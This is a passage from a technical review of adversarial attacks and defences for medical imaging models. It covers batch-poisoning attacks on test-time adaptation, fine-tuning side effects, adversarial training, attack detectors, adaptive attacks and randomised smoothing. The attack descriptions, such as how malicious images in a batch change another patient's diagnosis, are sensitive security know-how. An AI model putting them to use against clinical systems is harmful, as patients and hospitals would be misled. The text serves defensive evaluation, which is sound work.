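Adaptation raised accuracy by about 30 points but left robust accuracy at zero when the network started from ordinary weights, and it raised both when the network started from robust weights. Adaptation can therefore preserve a network's existing protection, but it doesn't create any. Using teachers gave better results than robust starting weights with CDAN and slightly worse results with DANN.

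The comparisons above involve no medical images, so it's unclear how well this approach would work on them. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, ordinary ImageNet weights helped eye models a lot and pathology models not at all, and the benefit of robust ImageNet weights might vary as much. If many products started from the same few public robust networks, attackers would also have good surrogates. *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation* (2024) addresses transfer learning and attacks together in medicine.

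An attacker can also work without labels. *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a version of FGSM that treats the model's pseudo-labels as correct. A tester at a new hospital can use the same method before anyone has labelled the images and count how many predictions change, which measures the model's stability but not its accuracy.

### When one image changes another patient's result

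Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to the images it is about to diagnose. Many methods do this through batch normalisation, a step that subtracts an average from each feature and divides by the standard deviation. Both numbers normally come from the training images, but these methods calculate them from the current batch. If a scanner raises a feature in every image, it also raises the batch average, so subtracting that average cancels the difference.

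The result for one patient then depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose a feature averages 5 across a batch of ten X-rays, and one patient's value is 6. The patient is above average, which counts towards disease. If someone alters another X-ray so that its value rises from 5 to 25, the average becomes 7, and the patient is now below it even though their own image hasn't changed.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that an attacker can exploit this. They used PGD to compute malicious images that made the model give a chosen wrong answer for one untouched photograph in the same batch of 200. The table shows the range of success rates across six adaptation methods.

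| Photographs | Malicious images in the batch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5 | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 93–99% |
| CIFAR-10-C (small corrupted photographs, 10 classes) | 10 | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83–93% |

An attacker can also try to cause errors across the whole batch. With 20 malicious images, the error rate on the remaining ImageNet-C photographs rose from 48% to 79% for the simplest adaptation method. The malicious images in these tests could look like anything. But even when changes to the images were limited to eight grey levels, the targeted attack succeeded nearly every time with 32 malicious images.

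These results assume an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can read the other images in the batch. The dishonest dermatologist in the insurer example can do neither. An intruder on a hospital network might manage both, but could usually alter the victim's image directly. Attacking through other images in the batch has the advantage of leaving the victim's file intact, so comparing it with the scanner's original would not reveal the attack.

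Wu and colleagues tried two main defences. Starting from an adversarially trained model cut the attack's success rate by about 80% with eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Mixing the batch's averages with those from training also helped. When the training values had 60% of the weight, an attack with 20 malicious images on an adversarially trained model succeeded about 20% of the time.

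Another option is to replace the batch average with the median, which a few extreme values hardly move. *MedBN* (2024) does this (the "Med" stands for median, not medical). On street scenes, with one malicious image in a batch of three, it reduced the success rate of a targeted attack from 69% to 0%, but the model's outlines were slightly less accurate when there was no attack. Attacks have since become harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen, 2026) describes one that affects only images carrying a chosen trigger and keeps the overall mix of answers looking normal. Nguyen reports that it withstands existing defences.

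There appears to be no published test of this risk on a medical model. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares 20 methods on seven types of medical image, but it is about domain shift. Some medical methods avoid the problem by design. *Test-Time Adaptable Neural Networks for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) fits a small normalisation module to each image separately and freezes most of the network, so one patient's scan can't affect another's. Wu and colleagues note that single-image methods usually perform worse than batch methods. For a diagnosis, I think keeping patients' scans independent is worth some loss of accuracy.

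Even without an attacker, subtracting the batch average could remove the sign of disease along with the scanner's effect if nearly everyone in the batch has fluid in the lungs. The tester should run the same image in many ordinary batches, including some with mostly sick patients, and count how often the diagnosis changes.

### Fine-tuning that damages performance elsewhere

MedSAM is a segmentation model trained on more than a million medical images. A user draws a box around a structure, and the model outlines the structure inside. In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedSAM on 2,594 skin photographs and compared its Dice overlap with that of the original model.

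They compared six fine-tuning methods. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Visual prompt tuning adds trainable inputs to the encoder, at one layer (shallow) or every layer (deep), and also trains the decoder, the part that produces the outline. The table gives the change in Dice, averaged over several levels of error in the user's box.

| What training changed | Same skin collection | Another skin collection | Ultrasound and mammograms |
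|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in encoder and decoder | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
| Shallow visual prompts and decoder | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.172 |
| Deep visual prompts and decoder | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |
| Decoder only | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| LoRA in encoder only | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Encoder and decoder in full | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |

The method with the largest gain on skin photographs also had the largest loss on breast ultrasound images. This loss matters to a hospital that uses one model in several departments. It's weaker evidence about moving a skin model to another hospital, because ultrasound is a far bigger change than a new camera. The second skin collection is a closer comparison, and most methods made almost no difference there on average. With training boxes of randomly varying accuracy, all six methods improved on both skin collections, but all still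 lost performance on breast images.

Haralovic and colleagues found that performance on breast images fell most in models whose decoder differed most from the original, and that the drop was only weakly related to changes in the encoder. They therefore recommend full fine-tuning, or encoder-only LoRA where computing power is limited. But full fine-tuning used a tenth of the learning rate of the other methods, which could explain why changing 93.7 million parameters did less harm than changing 4.4 million. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each method.

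The study measured the effects of domain shift and inaccurate boxes but included no computed attacks, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made MedSAM easier or harder to fool.

### Training on shifted wave patterns

Some developers use attacks as a training tool for domain generalisation. *PhaseAT* (Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, which uses the Fourier transform to describe an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets the position of its peaks). According to the paper, scanners and stains mostly change the amplitudes, while the phases carry most of the visible structure.

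PhaseAT keeps the amplitudes fixed and uses five PGD-like steps to search for small phase shifts that raise the model's loss. It changes only the brightness of the image. The model then trains on the original and altered images with equal weight.

The researchers tested it on microscope images of lymph nodes from five medical centres, training on four and testing on the fifth each time. Average accuracy rose from 77.9% with ordinary training to 85.7%. Across four collections of retinal photographs, it rose from 51.8% to 58.1%. When they trained on only one centre's lymph node images, the gains at the other centres varied widely, depending on the training centre. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 74.3% for one training centre, but only from 55.6% to 58.6% for another, where another method did equally well.

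These models started from random weights, and random phase shifts raised their average accuracy to 81.9%, so about half of PhaseAT's gain didn't depend on searching for harmful shifts. PhaseAT also helped less when the researchers started from ImageNet weights, as most developers would. Ordinary training then reached an average of 90.7%, and PhaseAT added only one point. At one centre, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 86.9% with PhaseAT.

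The explanation is also incomplete. If hospitals differ mostly in amplitude, training on altered amplitudes should help, but it left accuracy at 77.9%. A model that learns to ignore small phase shifts might also rely less on exact structure, whereas the researchers suggest it relies more on it.

PhaseAT reports results under domain shift but not accuracy under attack. Its training limits changes to an image's phase rather than to its grey levels, so it may offer little protection against ordinary pixel attacks. Checking this would require running AutoAttack.

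The word "perturbed" can cause similar confusion. *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models* (Filvantorkaman and Piri, 2026) reports that its method raised accuracy on perturbed medical questions from 69.1% to 75.6%. The method's stated aim is to handle noise, differences between scanners and missing data, so the gain isn't evidence of robustness to attacks.

### Four measurements before and after

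A developer who adapts a model should measure its accuracy on unaltered and attacked images from both the old and new hospitals, before and after adaptation.

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Old hospital, unaltered | 90% | 88% |
| Old hospital, attacked | 6% | 6% |
| New hospital, unaltered | 70% | 85% |
| New hospital, attacked | 5% | 5% |

The adaptation succeeds for ordinary use at the new hospital, where 150 more patients in every 1,000 get a correct answer, but it doesn't make the model harder to attack. Before adaptation, an attacker could turn 650 of 700 correct answers into wrong ones. Afterwards, they could do this to 800 of 850. The third row alone doesn't show this vulnerability.

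Whether this matters depends on the threat model. A hospital that uses the model to sort its worklist could reasonably accept the adapted version and keep monitoring it. An insurer that pays claims based on the model's output shouldn't treat the 85% as evidence that the model is safer. If robust accuracy had instead started at 40% and fallen to 5%, adaptation would have removed existing protection, and the developer should try a method that preserves it, such as using robust teachers or adversarial training on the local images.

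The comparison is fair only if the tester follows some rules:

- Use the same test patients before and after, and keep them out of the adaptation data, even if the method needs no labels.
- Keep the attack method, budget and intensity scale the same, but compute new perturbations for the adapted model. Perturbations from the old version would only test transferability.
- Keep the decision threshold fixed, or report the results with both the old and new thresholds.
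- Report sick and healthy patients separately.
- With test-time adaptation, let the model adapt during the attack, and also test whether malicious images change the results of untouched ones.

This test requires some labels, even if the adaptation method doesn't. With 200 labelled patients at the new hospital, a measured accuracy of 85% is compatible with a true value between about 79% and 89%, and a robust accuracy of 5% with one between about 3% and 9%. These ranges are narrow enough to confirm the pattern in the table. If the hospital has labels for only 200 patients, I would keep them for testing and adapt with unlabelled images, because using them all for fine-tuning would leave none to check whether it worked.

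## Defending a model and judging whether the defence works

Adapting a model to a new hospital rarely makes it harder to attack, so developers who need protection against attacks have to add it separately. They can train the model on attacked images, check images for signs of tampering, run the model on noisy copies of each image, or secure the files. Many defences have seemed to work only because nobody had yet designed an attack specifically to defeat them.

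### What adversarial training minimises

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal:

minimise over θ: average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

θ (theta) stands for the parameters of the model f. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the section on worst-case attacks, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the software runs PGD against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. It computes new perturbations each time because the model keeps changing, and perturbations computed for an earlier version may no longer cause errors.

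If the worst-case loss on an image were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could make the model misclassify it. Adversarial training can't guarantee this because PGD only estimates the worst case. Mądry and colleagues argued that the estimate is good. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were very similar. Other gradient attacks are therefore unlikely to do much better, but a rare perturbation that PGD misses could still exist. Their network for CIFAR-10 photographs classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

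They also found that a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images. Rodriguez and colleagues based their advice to choose the smallest adequate model on undefended networks, so it may be wrong for adversarially trained ones.

### How TRADES balances accuracy and stability

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts. Suppose a model misclassifies 8% of unaltered images. It classifies another 30% correctly, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can push them across. The error under attack is then 38%. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. For medical images, Mouton and colleagues used this version:

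loss = L(f(x), y) + β × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the unaltered one, and β (beta) sets the weight given to that difference.

Suppose a sick patient's score is 0.9, and a perturbation lowers it to 0.6. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. The loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.24 with β = 5, the value used in the medical experiments. The higher setting penalises the model much more for giving the two images different scores. As in self-supervised adversarial training, the second term doesn't use the label, so it can't correct a wrong answer.

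An extreme example from the TRADES paper shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose a diagnosis depends on one measurement between 0 and 1, and healthy and sick patients alternate in strips as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A model that matches the strips exactly makes no mistakes on unaltered measurements, but an attacker can always move a measurement into the next strip, so the model is wrong every time under attack. A model that always predicts "sick" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it has better robust accuracy even though it is medically useless.

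### Choosing the budget and counting the cost

Developers have to choose a perturbation budget before training. A model trained with too small a budget may fail against the attacks in the threat model, while too large a budget may stop the model from learning or teach it to ignore signs of disease that are only a few grey levels brighter than their surroundings. Training budgets in medical studies range from about 0.4 to 4 grey levels, so two models described as "adversarially trained" can have very different levels of protection.

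Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. On bowel tissue, for example, Mouton and colleagues' defended network lost 12.5 percentage points on unaltered images and gained 57.5 under AutoAttack. If every mistake is equally serious, the defended network makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than 12.5/(12.5 + 57.5), or about 18%, of the images. A hospital triage tool will probably never face attacks at close to that rate. An insurer might accept the lower clean accuracy even if attacks were much rarer, since each successful attack could lead to an unnecessary operation.

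The computing time is easier to predict. Each PGD step needs one forward and backward pass through the network, as does each parameter update, so training with 10-step PGD needs 11 passes per batch instead of the usual one. A model that normally takes two days to train would take about three weeks. Training on FGSM images needs only two passes per batch, but Mądry and colleagues point out important shortcomings in one-step training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns more generally that a model can overfit to the type of attack used in its training.

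### Results on CT, mammograms and MRI

One set of experiments tested adversarial training on lung nodules in CT scans, breast lesions in mammograms and brain lesions in MRI scans. For each type of scan, a VGG16 network classified lesions as cancerous or not. During adversarial training, each batch contained equal numbers of unaltered images and images perturbed with PGD.

| | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
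|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images, ordinary training | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Lowest accuracy under PGD, ordinary training | 25.6% | 23.5% | 6.3% |
| Largest gain under attack from adversarial training (points) | 42.9 | 35.7 | 73.2 |

The attack was probably more successful than the second row suggests. Each figure in that row is very close to the share of images that the network got wrong before the attack (24.6%, 23.6% and 6.4%). This would happen if the attack reversed every answer, making the wrong ones right. A worst-case test leaves wrong answers alone, so it would probably have brought accuracy close to zero.

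Adversarial training helped with all three kinds of image, but less as the budget grew. However, Hirano and colleagues found that it generally didn't make their models for skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays more robust. The experiments used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

### Separate normalisation for attacked images

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tried to avoid the drop in accuracy on unaltered images. They suspected that it came from batch normalisation, which adjusts each feature by its average. If a feature averages 5 on unaltered images and 7 on attacked ones, a shared layer subtracts about 6, which suits neither. They gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for each kind of image, and shared all other parameters.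 Training minimises the sum of the losses on unaltered and attacked images.

Han and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and standard adversarial training on 3,081 knee MRI slices, 6,691 pieces of lung CT scans and 191,027 chest X-rays. Standard adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on unaltered MRI and CT images. The loss was smaller on the X-rays, as one would expect if resisting attacks takes more data. With separate layers, the AUC did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

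Pneumonia was an exception. Only 2.4% of the X-rays were positive for it, and both adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable than the ordinary model. Developers may therefore still have to choose between clean accuracy and robustness for a rare disease, even with a very large dataset.

### Are transformers safer than convolutional networks?

A developer could try a different kind of network to avoid these drawbacks. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a convolutional ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. The researchers trained both to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, then tested them on 249 patients from a hospital in Aachen that had supplied no training images. The table gives the AUC under PGD, with attack budgets converted to grey levels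 on the assumption that pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

| Network | Training | No attack | 0.06 levels | 0.19 levels | 0.38 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

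With ordinary training, the transformer was much more robust than the ResNet-50. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 outperformed the ordinary transformer under all three attacks, and its AUC on unaltered images was only 0.004 lower. In these results, the training method mattered more than the type of network. On the harder task of telling two types of stomach cancer apart, the strongest attack reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000. Under the same attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 0.595 and the adversarially trained transformer reached 0.657.

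The abstract overstates the results when it describes transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust", because the largest gap in attack success between the two networks is about tenfold. All three perturbation budgets are also below half a grey level, so saving the altered image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the changes.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried a budget of about 25 grey levels, and attacks changed the answers of the ordinarily trained networks on only 52% to 64% of tissue images. The way they counted successes may explain these low rates, which would normally suggest a faulty attack. On BiT, a second convolutional network, three different attacks all succeeded on exactly 58.0% of images. That would happen if the attacks skipped images that the network already got wrong and succeeded on all the rest. If so, AutoAttack at 0.38 grey levels reversed about 89% of the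 ResNet-50's correct answers and 24% of the transformer's, so the transformer's advantage at this small budget is real.

Later studies disagree about transformers. On skin photographs, *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found that a transformer was less accurate under attack than ResNet-50 and VGG16. Adversarial training raised the transformer's accuracy on attacked images from 27.6% to 90.0%, but an improvement that large needs checking with attacks not used in training. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports that an unnoticeable change to a medical image can make a transformer's features match those of a completely different image.

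The fairest comparison on everyday photographs may be a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues, described in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025). When they matched a transformer and a convolutional network in size and trained them the same way, the difference in adversarial robustness disappeared. The transformer still did better on corrupted and unusual photographs. This fits the results on MedMNIST-C, where a vision transformer lost the least accuracy on corrupted medical images.

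Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a test on convolutional networks in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, the journal version of their earlier preprint. A fixed pattern computed on a transformer, with a budget of 20 grey levels, reduced the accuracy of KimiaNet, a convolutional network, from 92.75% to 46.89% on one collection of tissue images. The pattern's success therefore can't depend entirely on the way transformers divide an image into squares. A hospital also can't assume that a convolutional model is safe from attacks computed on a transformer.

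### Detecting attacked images

Developers can also try to detect attacked images and send them to a person, instead of making the model resist the attack. Ma and colleagues built detectors for their eye, chest and skin models. They attacked images that each model had classified correctly and recorded the features from its second-last layer. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate attacked images from unaltered ones.

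This detector had an AUC of at least 0.986 against all four attacks on all three kinds of image. A detector trained only on FGSM images also recognised the other three attacks perfectly. Some alternatives were much weaker, including one based on distances between neighbouring images, which had an AUC of only 0.65 against FGSM on skin photographs. According to Ma and colleagues, detectors often have an AUC below 0.80 against some attacks on everyday photographs. They think attacks on medical images are easier to detect because these attacks distort the network's features more.

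The attacks in these tests were designed to fool only the diagnostic model, so nothing prevented them from producing unusual features. The AUC of 0.986 therefore measures how well the detector catches attacks by someone who doesn't know it exists. An attacker who does know can look for a perturbation that changes the diagnosis and also keeps the detector's score low. Ma and colleagues expected that future attacks might produce features that look normal.

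False alarms are also a practical problem. If a hospital takes 500 X-rays a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will get five false alarms a day, probably without ever seeing an attack. They may soon ignore the warnings. Other developers use a denoiser, a program that tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues point out that neither approach offers any guarantee when it misses a perturbation.

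### Attacks designed for the defence

Without an adaptive attack, which takes the whole defence into account, a tester can easily mistake a broken attack for a strong defence.

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of four grey levels before the image reaches the linear toy model from the section on worst-case attacks. The model's output then changes in steps instead of smoothly, so a tiny change to a pixel almost always has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD doesn't update the image. A tester would report that the defence had stopped the attack.

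The model is about as easy to fool as before. With a budget of one grey level, an attacker can push about a quarter of the pixels over a rounding threshold in the direction that raises the sum. Each of those pixels then jumps by four levels, which together has the same effect as moving every pixel by one level. The sum still rises by about 1.97, more than the 1.52 needed to change the patient's diagnosis. The tester can find this attack by computing the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, then checking the result on the complete system.

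If a defence adds random changes to the image, the tester has to average the gradient over many of them, because a gradient computed for one change may be useless for the next. For a detector, the attack has to include the detector's score. If a system has several defences, the attack must get past all of them at once.

Ma and colleagues cite Athalye and colleagues (2018) for the conclusion that newer attacks can wholly or partly evade most defences. According to the TRADES paper, none of the defences that Athalye and colleagues reviewed kept more than about 47% accuracy under white-box attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises 2019 advice from Carlini and colleagues that testers should use adaptive attacks, try several kinds of attack, and check that each has run long enough for its result to stop changing. AutoAttack helps with the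 last two, but its standard version isn't adapted to an added detector or rounding step.

The same problem affects medical defences. Levy, Amit and Mirsky (2026), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, report that an informed attacker could evade all five advanced defences they examined.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a model certified robustness, which holds against every attack within a certain distance. The software adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. The best-known version, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats this version as one case of a more general method, which can also protect against tampering with training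 labels.

The guaranteed distance is called the certified radius. In its simplest form, it is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, which is 2.33 for p = 0.99. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. This radius is a distance over the whole image (the L2 norm). A change of that size, spread evenly over 224 by 224 pixels, alters each pixel by 0.58/224, or about two-thirds of a grey level on a 0 to 255 scale.

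The formula assumes the worst case, in which the decision boundary is flat and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. If the model gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, the image is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. After the attacker moves the image by 0.25, which is one standard deviation, it is still 1.33 standard deviations away, and the model gives the original answer on about 91% of noisy copies. That share falls to 50% only when the image has moved by 0.58. With any other shape of boundary, the share is at least as large after a move of the same size.

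| Share of noisy copies with the most common answer | Certified radius, σ = 0.25 | Spread evenly, in grey levels per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Changing every pixel by one grey level moves the image a distance of 0.88, which is outside the guaranteed radius even at 99.9% agreement, though the model's prediction may well stay the same. More noise would increase the radius if agreement stayed as high, but a σ of 0.25 is already 64 grey levels, which could hide a faint nodule completely. Smoothing is therefore likely to reduce accuracy more on subtle diseases than on obvious ones.

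The tester also has to estimate p by running the model many times. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident only that p is at least 0.97, which gives a radius of 0.47. If 1,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.69, but every diagnosis then takes 1,000 runs of the model.

The guarantee covers only the combined answer from the noisy copies, so it doesn't apply if the hospital runs the model once on the plain image. A wrong answer can also be certified, because the guarantee is only that the answer won't change. A useful report therefore gives the share of test images that are both correct and certified at a stated radius. This share is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. If 40% of images are correct and certified at a radius of 0.5, and an attack limited to the same radius leaves 65% correct, the smoothed model's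 robust accuracy at that radius is between 40% and 65%.

### Protection outside the model

Levy and colleagues recommend digital signatures and better security for the whole system, neither of which depends on the model. With a digital signature, the scanner calculates a short code from the pixel values and signs it with a secret key. Before running the model, the server recalculates the code and compares it with the signed one. Changing a single pixel by one grey level changes the code, so the check fails however the perturbation was designed.

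A signature can't protect an image that someone tampers with before the scanner signs it. An image taken with a patch on the camera lens would get a valid signature, and so would a photograph that a dishonest dermatologist took from a carefully chosen angle. Shrinking or compressing a signed image also invalidates its signature, so the hospital has to keep the signed original and run each later step on a trusted server, or have each step sign its own output. Anyone who steals the scanner's key can sign false images.

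Securing the archive makes it harder for an attacker to reach the files. The hospital can encrypt images as they travel between the scanner, the archive and the model's server, restrict who can replace a stored image, and keep a record of every change. Limiting how many images one user can submit makes it harder to learn about the model by trial and error. These measures also help against ransomware and swapped images. For a hospital, they are probably a better first investment than adversarial training. An insurer gains less from them, because the person it needs protection from supplies the image.

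Review by a doctor is the last safeguard, but a doctor can't be expected to see the perturbation. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues showed a doctor tissue images with perturbations of 50 different strengths. The doctor could detect the changes only above about 48 grey levels for perturbations computed on the ResNet-50, and 33 for those computed on the transformer. The test used one doctor and altered versions of three images, so it can't establish a general threshold, and changes are easier to see in X-rays. But the attacks that fooled the networks were about a hundred times smaller than these thresholds.

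A doctor who reads the image independently can catch the model's wrong diagnosis without noticing the perturbation. This works best if the doctor decides before seeing the model's answer, which might influence them. It doesn't work when nobody can check the answer by looking at the image. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will respond to a treatment, where a mistake might not become clear until much later.

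If doctors can review only some images, a hospital could attack each image and send them the ones where the model's answer is easiest to change. In the cancer experiments, researchers set aside the 20% of test images whose answers were easiest to change, and accuracy on the rest rose by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI. The method needs no labels, so the hospital could use it on new patients. However, these images usually have scores close to the threshold, so sending doctors the images with scores closest to the threshold might work just as well with far less computing. Neither method would reliably catch an image that an attacker has already pushed far past the threshold.

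### A checklist, applied to one defence

The separate normalisation layers are a good test case because Han and colleagues claim that the layers make a model robust to attacks without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images.

| Question | What a convincing answer includes | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | Attacks, corruptions and new hospitals reported separately | Attacks and an outside hospital, plus more readable saliency maps |
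| How large were the changes? | Norm, intensity scale and resolution | At most 0.005 per pixel in training, on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels; 256 by 256 pixels for X-rays |
| How strong was the attack? | Several methods, many steps and restarts, and a very large budget as a check | PGD at a range of budgets; the training attack takes ten steps from a single starting point |
| Did the attack target the whole defence? | Perturbations computed through the exact system that the hospital will run | Unclear, because the network has two sets of normalisation layers |
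| What did the defence cost? | Results on unaltered images, with enough patients to detect a meaningful loss | No significant loss on 202 X-rays; slightly worse for three findings on 22,433 outside images |
| Were the test patients new? | No patient in both training and test sets | Yes for the outside X-rays; the researchers split the MRI slices at random, so slices from one scan could be in both sets |
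| Has anyone repeated it? | A separate team, with its own attacks | A partly overlapping team found good protection in pathology, but no more than from standard adversarial training |

The fourth row matters most because the hospital doesn't know whether someone has attacked a new X-ray, so it has to decide which set of normalisation layers to use. The good accuracy on clean images comes from the layers for unaltered images, but the evidence of robustness appears to come from the layers for attacked ones. Han and colleagues report that the model's loss surface changes dramatically when they switch between the two sets, so the model may not be accurate and robust at the same time. Adding a detector to choose between the two sets would give the attacker another part to fool.

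The claim about accuracy is also less certain than it sounds. If 40 of the 202 patients have a disease and the true AUC is 0.85, the measured AUC could easily be off by 0.08. The researchers counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001, so a real loss could go unnoticed. The 22,433 outside X-rays are better evidence, and the loss on them was small.

Six radiologists rated how well the saliency maps for X-rays pointed to the disease, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating rose from 0.57 with ordinary training to 2.69 with separate layers, but this doesn't show that the model resists attacks.

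A hospital could reasonably conclude that adversarial training made a chest X-ray model much less sensitive to PGD perturbations of around one grey level. It shouldn't yet accept that using separate layers for unaltered and attacked images provides this protection without worsening performance on unaltered images. To check, a tester would send every image through the layers for unaltered images, run AutoAttack through those layers, and report the clean and attacked AUC together. The tester would then repeat this with the other layers and compare both results with standard adversarial training.
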